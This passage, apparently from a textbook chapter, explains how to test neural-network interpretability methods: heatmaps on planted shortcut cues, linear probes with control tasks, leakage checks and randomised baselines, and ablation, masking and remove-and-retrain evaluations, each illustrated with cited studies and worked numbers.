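On marked pictures, both methods found the shortcut almost every time. The zeros in the first row serve as a control, showing that the peak doesn't fall on a white square just because the square is bright.

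The clean pictures are harder to interpret. The class activation map peaked in the corner 92% of the time, even though the corner of these pictures contains nothing unusual. Birchfield counts this in favour of class activation maps, since they detect the shortcut even when its trigger is absent. He suggests that averaging the gradients over the whole grid removes noise that disturbs the saliency map.

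A heatmap that highlights an empty corner can be correct. Every car in the training data had the square, so its absence is evidence for a cat, and the network may use it. Zhou and colleagues warn that tests often don't account for this and so count a correct heatmap as wrong. In their own experiments, they counted the cue's area as correct in both classes, and the methods placed 59% of the heatmap there when the cue was present and 56% when it was absent.

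But the missing square can't explain all of the shortcut network's answers. Suppose half of the clean pictures show cats and the network got all the cats right. An accuracy of 63% then means it also recognised about a quarter of the cars, even without the square. For those cars, something else in the picture must have outweighed the empty corner, and a peak in the corner would mislead anyone asking why the network answered "car".

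So nobody knows how often the peak should fall in the corner on clean pictures, and 92% is not necessarily better than 56%. It would help to split the figures by the network's answer, and to paint a square into the corner of each clean picture and record how much the answer changes. The sample may also be small. All the peak rates are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 pictures, and the 95% interval for the 56% would then run from about 37% to 75%.

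If a person saw only clean pictures, the heatmap would highlight an ordinary patch of background, with no sign that the network was sensitive to a white square there. They might conclude that the network relies on the sky, or dismiss the bright corner of the heatmap as noise. The location would be right, but they could identify the cue only by finding a marked picture or by changing that corner of the picture and testing the network again.

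### From planted cues to natural ones

A white square is about as easy to find as a cue can be, because it is small, bright, always in the same place and perfectly predictive of the label. Some natural cues, such as hospital timestamps and photographers' watermarks, are similar, but others, such as the lighting in one clinic or the grain of one camera, are spread over the whole picture. In the bird experiments, the methods did best on watermarks and worst on blurring, so success with a planted square is weak evidence of how well a method would detect lighting.

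A cue's visibility can also affect its share of the heatmap. When Zhou and colleagues made their cues more visible, that share generally rose with SHAP but stayed about the same with Grad-CAM. All the networks in such a comparison rely on the cue, so a method that follows visibility will understate a faint cue that the network uses heavily.

Planted cues can also make methods look worse than they are. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their changes create artificial pictures and that the methods' problems may be less severe on natural data.

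The biggest difference is that natural cues compete with real content. In the bird experiments with r = 0.5, the birds themselves predicted nothing, and the correct share for the cue was close to 100%. When r is higher, the network can use both the bird and the cue, and the correct share depends on how one divides the credit. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value, the rule from game theory behind SHAP. For a cue that predicts the label perfectly and a network that is always right, it gives

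share of the cue ≥ 1.5 − r

With r = 0.7, the cue should get at least 80% of the credit. With r = 1, when nobody has changed the labels, any share from 50% to 100% is acceptable. Ordinary datasets resemble the r = 1 case, so the test gives its clearest answer under conditions that are rare in natural data. When the researchers raised r from 0.5 to 1, the share of credit SHAP gave the watermark fell as expected, but for most other cues the maps hardly changed.

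A researcher who suspects that a network relies on a particular natural cue can plant a similar one at several strengths and record the strength at which the heatmap stops showing it. Birchfield sets a version of this test as an exercise, asking readers to shrink the square to two pixels or dim it to grey. Readers must first check that the network still relies on the weaker square, because a heatmap should leave out a cue the network doesn't use.

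## Training probes to see whether the concept is encoded

The constructed head failed to link pronouns to their nouns on 400 new sentences, but the model's activations may still encode the right noun. Nobody planted this concept, so researchers have no known answer to compare a heatmap with. They can instead train a probe to read the right noun from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, that is evidence that the activations encode it.

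### Building a linear probe

In the constructed model, the researcher could probe the activations at the pronoun:

1. Run the model on sentences with three nouns before a pronoun, and save the vector at the pronoun after one chosen layer. The model's own parameters stay as they are.
2. Label each sentence with the place of the right noun: first, second or third.
3. Train the probe on some of the sentences. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the saved vector. Training adjusts the table W and the three numbers in b until the probe gives the correct labels a high probability.
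4. Test the probe on other sentences.

If h has 768 entries, as in BERT, the probe has 3 × 768 + 3 = 2,307 numbers to adjust. It can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on up to 769 sentences, so high accuracy on the training sentences is hardly evidence that h encodes the concept.

The researcher should also compare test accuracy with a baseline. The third noun is always the nearest one, so a probe that learned only to answer "third" would be right for 62.5% of the 400 news pronouns. It would score zero on the 150 sentences in which the nearest noun is wrong, so the researcher should again report accuracy on those sentences separately.

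### Splits that leak

Suppose the researcher generates sentences from templates such as "The [person] found a [thing] in the [place] before she left", where the right noun always comes first. If the same template appears in training and test sentences, the probe's answers can depend on the template instead of on reference. Repeated words cause the same problem. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), which probes for relations between words, therefore splits its data by dictionary form. If "body" and "leg" form a training pair, no test pair contains "body", "bodies", "leg" or "legs". This leaves less data, because the researchers have to discard every pair with one word on each side of the split.

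In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) corrected a leak between the training and test data in his earlier results. He had trained a linear probe on a language model's vectors for pairs of replies to the same request, to pick the reply that a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy. Each pair had supplied two rows of data, the difference between the two replies' vectors and the same difference with its sign reversed, and for some pairs one row was in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe multiplies a row by its weights and checks the sign of the result. If a training row correctly gives 2, the other row gives −2, which is also correct, so the probe gets the test row right without having learned anything about preference.

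When Kirin kept both rows of a pair on the same side of the train/test split, accuracy was about 61%. The leak may not explain the whole drop, because the corrected test also used far more data and kept the end of long conversations, where the replies differ.

A leak can also push a score below chance. Kirin's other probe judged one reply at a time and got only 21.75% right. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply to the same request was in the training data with the opposite label, and the probe tended to repeat that label. He had published the low score as evidence that models store preference only as a comparison between replies, but the score rose to 54.9% with a clean split. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes the same effect in another dataset of near-identical pairs, where accuracy at one layer was 24.4% with a leaky split and 56% with a clean one.

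Leaks affect some results more than others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tries to detect false answers to questions about scientists, and splitting its data by question put the same scientist on both sides. One probe on a Llama model had an AUROC of 0.904 with that split and 0.765 when the researchers split by person, although the two tests also differed in how they reused the data. Another detection method's AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), error-detecting probes on five models scored within 0.003 of their original AUROC after the researchers put all variants of a problem on the same side. Kirin's check is to count the units, such as pairs, people or templates, that appear on both sides of the split, and the count has to be zero.

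### New sources and plain word counts

Even when a collection is cleanly split into training and test sets, a probe can learn features specific to that collection. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from seven models' activations. They used essays from nine collections in seven languages and measured agreement with the official levels by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average kappa was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same mixture of collections as the training essays, and 0.379 when they came from a collection left out of training.

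A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length also did worse on new collections, but its performance dropped less than the probes' did, so their lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Some of the drop may come from differences in how the collections assign levels, which no probe could predict. Still, most of what looked like a representation of proficiency did not carry over to new collections.

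This kind of baseline can show that a test is too easy. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier that only counted words in the prompts recovered the label with an AUROC of 0.993 on 400 items, compared with about 0.515 with shuffled labels. A high probe score on those prompts would be weak evidence of anything beyond wording. For the constructed model, the researcher can train the same kind of classifier on the sentences themselves and then check whether the probe still works on paraphrases.

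### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the task by itself. If the property is a word's part of speech, the probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article. It then only needs the activations to identify which word is present.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do this. They gave every distinct word a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can only learn such tags by memorising them, so they defined

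selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. The probes with a hidden layer can combine activations in non-linear ways.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
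| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with the large hidden layer gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random tags. Its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo, because it does nearly as well on meaningless tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it lowered selectivity slightly, to 4.1.

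Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps with both tasks.

A control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, whereas ordinary label shuffling gives each sentence or token a new random label. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses shuffled labels to find the chance level, and counts a probe as successful only if it beats that level significantly and by at least 5%. This guards against luck, but a probe can still pass by memorising words, because a probe trained on shuffled labels has no link between word and label to memorise. A control task keeps that link, so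 it can measure memorising, but only if the test words also occur in training. A split by word prevents this kind of memorising.

For the constructed model, the researcher could randomly assign "first", "second" or "third" to each main verb, so that, for example, every sentence with "found" gets the label "second". If the probe learned these labels almost as well as the real ones, it might be memorising verbs.

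Control tasks may misjudge how much a probe learns by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate classifier. It reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, which is the gap between those scores, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested that it learned the least by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The activations also contain the identity of each word, which the control task depends on.

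Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

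### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any help. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they repeat this with more and more data. The total length is

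L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained so far gives to the correct labels. With three possible labels, a label costs 1.58 bits when the probe knows nothing and 0.15 bits when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. A probe that needs a lot of data before it predicts well therefore produces a long code, however accurate it is in the end.

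They used a large probe with two hidden layers, again on ELMo and parts of speech. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors at the input | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |

On the word vectors, probes predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten sizes and types of probe. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of the ten settings, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. With description length, the researcher also doesn't have to choose a probe size, because a larger probe can't improve its score just by memorising.

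### What the input already contains

A selective probe with a clean test set can still succeed by using information that the model did not compute. Word vectors contain a good deal of grammar and meaning even before the first layer. Voita and Titov tested probes on deciding whether two marked phrases refer to the same thing, a task close to the constructed example. The word vectors alone gave 89.9% accuracy, and ELMo's first layer gave 92.9%. When they replaced all the weights above the word vectors with random numbers, the first layer still gave 90.7%.

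Description length separated the trained and random first layers more clearly, at 51,000 bits for the trained layer and 65,000 for the random one. But it doesn't settle every close case either. On the second layer, the result depended on the method of calculation. The online version favoured the trained model (55,000 bits to 65,000), while a version that directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's parameters slightly favoured the random one (54,300 to 56,800).

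*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its test against randomised networks to three probing tasks, using 100 randomised copies of the model for each. It calculates the p-value as described for heatmaps.

For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative. The probe did much better than chance at every layer of the trained model. But its performance wasn't statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the randomised copies at any layer, although the gap tended to grow in later layers. Even random activations depend on which words the text contains, and words like "awful" are strong clues to sentiment.

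The part-of-speech test used one probe per layer, trained on the activations at each token in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies, and the differences between BERT and those copies were much smaller than the differences between BERT and a baseline that always picks the most common tag.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations at their names in Pythia-160M. For this task, the randomised copies kept the learned word vectors. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. The word vectors alone scored about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers scored higher than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers. The model does build up some information about location, but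 a researcher who compared its last layer only with guessing would also attribute to that layer the information already in the word vectors.

The paper warns against concluding that the other BERT layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers. The test measures how much the trained model adds, so a layer can encode parts of speech and still fail the test. A non-significant result may also reflect a small sample.

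Testing several layers raises the problem of multiple comparisons again. With 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0042, and 100 randomised copies can't give one below 0.0099. The researcher would need at least 239 copies, or would have to choose the layer beforehand.

### Encoded but not needed

Even information that a model gains in training may be irrelevant to its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained recurrent and simpler models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the judgement. They then probed the models for tense on sentences whose tense did vary, with no overlap in the relevant words between training and test.

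A probe for tense was 82.8% accurate on one recurrent model after this training and 82.9% accurate after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Most of the information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the models started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 61% to 64%, and was again about the same whether or not tense was useful for the task.

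In an artificial version of the task, Ravichander and colleagues had models compare the first letters of two strings made of a's and b's. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could tell from a string's vector whether the string contained one. Larger vectors kept more of this information, while accuracy on the main task stayed the same. The researchers didn't test transformers, but their result still shows that a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

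### Removing what the probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the activations. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always giving the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Because any deletion can do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

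The table shows results for BERT's last layer, where the vectors have 768 dimensions. Before any deletion, about 94% of the word predictions were right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removing the property | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
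| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase quite well, but deleting that information did not harm the model's predictions. Deleting parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions as a control. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, and deleting them did the most damage, but that result is hard to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions at random also ruins the predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

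In these experiments, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked that word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered its score by 0.8 points and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, slightly more than the random controls did. So whether a model needs a property depends on the task, and also on the layer, since an earlier layer may already have used it.

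Many researchers delete only the direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, June 2026) explains why this fails. Suppose a model stores a property y twice, in the vector (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second entry. If the model also used the second entry, its answers stay the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't need y.

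Jiang found this in small models trained on tasks such as parity, which means tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After he deleted one direction, new probes almost always reached the original accuracy. On parity and one other task, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy above chance. Repeated deletion, as in amnesic probing, removed 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, and deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%.

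Repeated deletion can still leave some of the property readable. In seven of those ten combinations, at least one run reached Jiang's cap of 100 deleted directions before the probe fell to chance. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. In one run on parity, a new probe was at chance after 23 deletions, but the model solved the task as well as before, presumably because it encoded the answer in a form that linear probes miss.

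### What a probe adds to a heatmap claim

If a probe on the constructed model picked the right noun in most of the 150 difficult sentences, and did much better than probes on randomised copies, that would support the claim that the activations at the pronoun encode which noun it refers to. It would not establish the caption's claim about the head, because the vector at the pronoun combines the outputs of all 12 heads in that layer with everything that earlier layers have added, and any of them may have supplied the information.

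The researcher can narrow this down by probing the vector just before and just after the head's layer, and the output of the head alone. But a successful probe of the head's output would not show that the information came from the position with the brightest square. Because earlier layers mix information between positions, the head could pass on information about the right noun while its brightest square is on the wrong one. If the right noun's value vector is short, the head could also take little from that noun despite a bright square there.

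A failed probe is only weak evidence against the caption. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails, it shows only that the property isn't linearly readable where the researcher looked. The model may encode it in another layer, at another word or in a non-linear form.

Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer's heatmaps to examine. Jiang trained Pythia-160M to track how deeply brackets are nested. Probes predicted the depth best from the last of its 12 layers, but deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy most four layers earlier, by about 30 points. The deletion is too crude to show what the model relies on, but a researcher who printed heatmaps only from the layer with the best probe would have missed the layer where the deletion had the largest effect.

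## Removing parts of the model to see whether the pattern is used

A probe can find the right noun in the activations at the pronoun even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the model uses the constructed head, the researcher removes the head and checks whether the model's answers get worse. The researcher has to decide what to remove, what to put in its place, what to measure, and what to compare the damage with.

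### What to remove

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, studied how LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 name the objects in a photograph and give the coordinates of a box around one of them. In separate experiments they removed:

- part of the input, by replacing the vectors of the image patches that show the object
- attention links, by stopping the tokens after the picture from attending to the object's patches, usually in four layers at a time
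- whole heads, by setting their outputs to zero

Researchers can also remove a direction from the activations, as in amnesic probing.

Blocking a single link comes closest to testing a heatmap, because each square stands for one link. Removing the constructed head takes away every square, including those the caption doesn't mention, so any drop in performance may come from something else the head does. The researcher could instead block only the link from the pronoun to the noun it gives the largest weight. But if softmax then spreads the blocked weight over the other positions, that alone can change the output.

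### What to put in its place

A network needs some number at every step, so removing a part means replacing its values.

| Replacement | What the model loses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The part's whole contribution, including anything that is the same for every input | Later layers receive values unlike any they met in training |
| Average over many inputs | Whatever varies from input to input | The average may be a value that never occurs |
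| Value from another input | Information about this input, exchanged for information about the other | The result depends on the choice of the other input |

Suppose one entry of a head's output lies between 4.9 and 5.1 for every sentence. Later layers were trained with this entry near 5, so setting it to zero may make the model's answers much worse even if the small variation carries no information. Replacing the entry with its average, 5, removes only the variation.

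The choice between replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with averages doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems. The score on those problems dropped by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, with a standard deviation of about 6 for both. Removing five random heads lowered the score by 6.0%.

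Taking values from another input can show what a part transmits. Schaumlöffel and colleagues paired photographs with copies in which software had painted out the object. They ran a model on both versions and copied one head's activations from the original run into the run without the object. To measure how far this restored the right answer, they calculated

mediation fraction = (P without object − P after copying) / (P without object − P with object)

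where P is perplexity, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. If the perplexity is 10 without the object, 2 with it and 6 after copying, the fraction is 4/8 = 0.5. This tests whether one head's activations are enough to bring the answer back, whereas zeroing the head tests whether the model can manage without it.

### What to measure and what to compare it with

Accuracy changes only when an answer changes, so also recording the probability of the right answer can reveal smaller effects. The results also depend on the test inputs. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) replaced the outputs of single heads with averages and listed the 20 heads whose removal most reduced the influence of names on a model's output scores when the names were swapped. With the original names, 19 of these 20 removals did not change the accuracy. Anyone who had tested only the original names would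 have called those 19 heads unimportant.

As in amnesic probing, the drop in performance should be compared with the drop from a random control, in which the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same kind are ablated. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, suppressed the heads of a vision-language model that attended most to the picture. With 20 heads suppressed, the share of captions that another model judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%, while accuracy on questions about pictures stayed at 68%. Without a random control, we can't tell how much caption accuracy would have fallen if 20 other heads had been suppressed.

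Researchers design random controls in different ways. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) drew five random sets from heads outside the top ranks, each as large as the set of ranked heads. Leaving out the top heads makes the control somewhat easier to beat. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used 16 random sets for one score but only three for another. Three sets give a poor idea of how much the damage varies by chance.

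The control heads should also be distributed over the layers in the same way as the ranked heads. If the ranked heads are mostly in early layers, and removing early heads usually does more damage, they will look important because of their position rather than their ranking. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) acknowledges that its control matched the number of heads but not their distribution over layers.

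### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two scores test whether the highlighted part of an input matters to the answer. Comprehensiveness is the loss after removing what is highlighted, and sufficiency is the loss after keeping only that. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for text as

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

where x is the text, r is the highlighted part, and m is the probability the model gives to the answer it chose for the full text. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low value is the good result. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains, a faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

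Suppose a model gives the review "a dull and lifeless film" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The other probabilities in this table are also made up.

| Highlighted | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| dull, lifeless | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

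"Dull" alone is enough to produce the answer, but removing it has little effect because "lifeless" supports the same answer. A researcher who computed only comprehensiveness would rate "dull" almost as low as "film".

Both scores also depend on how much of the text a heatmap highlights, so two heatmaps are comparable only if they highlight the same amount. A heatmap that highlights the whole text has perfect sufficiency, and its comprehensiveness is the loss from deleting everything. *ERASER* therefore averages the scores over selections of several sizes.

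### Hiding what a vision-language model attends to

In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (April 2026) used comprehensiveness to test attention maps. They had extended an open eight-billion-parameter vision-language model to write a sub-question, gather information about it from the picture, and then write a reason and an answer. A separate module, the visual grounder, gathers the information and has its own attention weights. The test used V* Bench, which has questions about fine details in pictures and the relative positions of objects.

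| What the researchers masked | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8% | |
| Random regions | 77.7% | 6.1 points |
| The same number of regions, chosen by the grounder's attention | 36.5% | 47.3 points |

This experiment is stronger evidence than the one by Mann and colleagues, who hid the most attended 30% of patches but did not compare the result with hiding random patches. Masking random regions lowers the score by 6.1 points, so choosing the regions by attention accounts for the other 41.2 points of the drop.

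The 36.5% may be close to what guessing would score. The scores for the two kinds of question imply that about 60% of the questions are about details and 40% about positions. If detail questions have four possible answers and position questions have two, guessing would score 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 50% = 35%. The model would then have lost nearly all its information about the answer.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the grounder's attention "faithfully captures" the regions critical to the model's predictions. The experiment shows that these regions contain what the model needs, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the grounder's attention. Any model will fail to answer a question about the colour of a small object if someone covers that object. A person who had never seen the attention map could circle the object and produce a mask that does the same damage. To test whether the answer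 depends on the attention, the researchers would have to leave the picture unchanged and alter the attention, for instance by directing it to random regions.

The training also helped the maps look right, because in the last stage a correct answer earned an extra reward if the grounder's attention resembled a map from another vision-language model. Random regions are also scattered over the picture, while attended regions often lie together and can cover a whole object. A stricter control would move a mask of the same shape to another object.

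Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared more kinds of mask in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They replaced about 8% of the patches with an average patch vector. They chose the patches from an outline of the object, from integrated gradients, or at random.

| Patches replaced | Score for boxes | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% |
| On the object | 5.9% | 19.4% |
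| Highest integrated gradients | 15.8% | 44.0% |
| Random | 35.1% | 56.6% |

The outline came from annotations of the photograph, without any information about the model, and it did the most damage. The saliency scores did clearly more damage than the random control, but they missed patches that the model needed. The comparison somewhat favours the outline, because the researchers kept only photographs in which the models found the object until software painted it out.

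### Inputs the model never saw in training

A masked picture contains something that ordinary photographs don't, such as a black square in the middle of a face. If the training data had no such squares, training didn't determine how the model should respond to them. The model may process the edge of the square as the edge of an object. Accuracy can then fall because the mask added something misleading, even if the hidden pixels were irrelevant.

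Text has the same problem. A model trained on complete sentences may respond unpredictably to a list of three highlighted words, which is the kind of input used to measure sufficiency. Deleting a word can also leave a normal sentence with a different meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good".

A random control adds a similar amount of masking, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because many small holes may confuse a model more or less than one large hole. The researcher can repeat the test with several fillings, such as black, the average colour, a blurred copy and a realistic painted background. If the loss changes greatly from one filling to another, the filling causes much of it.

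### Retraining on masked pictures

Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed making masked pictures familiar by training on them. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Use the saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in all of them.
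3. Train a new model of the same design on the altered pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and repeat with other shares.

They trained five models for each method and share, to allow for chance differences between runs. If accuracy falls, the top-ranked pixels held information that the rest of the picture can't replace.

They showed the difference on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. When they removed those four last, the retrained models kept their accuracy until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained. Without retraining, accuracy fell earlier, although the model had lost only useless inputs.

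Retraining takes computing time, and it also means that the test no longer measures the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of new models, so its results reflect which features of the dataset are informative more than which ones the original model uses. Suppose a model recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, and its heatmap correctly highlights the watermark. If the researcher removes the watermark from every image, a new model learns to recognise the horse itself and is just as accurate. ROAR then gives the correct heatmap a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that another feature might contain the same information, and they tested several shares partly to detect such cases.

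The new model can also learn from the masks. If the removed pixels follow the outline of a horse, the shape of the hole reveals the label. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed filling holes with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the outline harder to detect.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished heatmaps by fixed rules that used neither the model nor the data. These changes couldn't add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR scores. On three image datasets, blurrier masks tended to score better, including with the filling that Rong and colleagues proposed. A better ROAR score therefore doesn't prove that one heatmap reveals more about a model than another.

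Training a single copy on pictures with randomly placed masks avoids the leak, because random masks are unrelated to the label, but the copy is still a different model from the one in use. A team that trains its own model can include random masks from the start, and can then test the model it uses on masked pictures like those in the training data.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests of language models avoid cutting a heatmap into highlighted and unhighlighted words. Instead, they keep each word with a probability equal to its score and set the vectors of the other words to zero. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the trials. The test compares D, the change in the model's output probabilities with these words kept, with D₀, the change when every word is blank:

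soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D) / D₀

A high value is good here, unlike in *ERASER*, and values below zero count as zero.

Huang and Chan (2026) showed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this score favors methods that give words high numbers. The expected number of words kept is the sum of those numbers, and it differed greatly between methods on film reviews.

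| Source of the scores | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Huang and Chan's own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |

Random numbers beat both the gradient and attention because they kept about four times as many words. To remove this advantage, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

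(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

Suppose four words have scores of 0.81, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.275. To reach a target average of 0.45, the exponent α must be 1/2, because the square roots of the scores are 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.45. The words are still ranked in the same order, and every method now keeps 45% of the words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for targets from 5% to 95%.

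With this control, random scores came last in sufficiency for both of the main models Huang and Chan tested, averaged over five datasets. But in comprehensiveness, random scores slightly beat attention on one model (0.779 to 0.768) and the gradient on the other (0.499 to 0.490). The methods beat random scores only at targets above about one half. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the task needs a lot of context or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

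They also ran a version that replaces words with zeros but holds the attention weights at their original values. This prevents the model from shifting its attention to the remaining words, so it separates the effect of losing a word's content from the effect of that shift. Neither version solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because a text with zeroed words is still unlike anything in the training data.

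### When a second path carries the same signal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a two-unit network that shows why a failed ablation is hard to interpret. Units A and B both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

| Removed (set to 0) | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

A probe could read X perfectly from either unit, but the output changes only if you remove both. A is enough to produce the right answer, but the network still produces it without A, as with "dull" in the film review.

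If we add a unit C that also copies X but has no connection to the output, removing C changes nothing either, so removing units one at a time doesn't distinguish an idle unit from one with a backup. Forcing each unit to 1 when X is 0 does, because only A changes the output. The equivalent for a head in a language model is to replace its activations with those from a sentence with a different answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence. After single removals, that means reporting that either path may be enough, without naming one as the mechanism.

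Large networks are harder to test this way because other parts may compensate for a removed one, which researchers call the hydra effect. The part that compensates may depend on the input, so there may be no general list of backups to remove. Testing every pair among 144 heads would take 10,296 ablations, and a function with three copies would survive them all.

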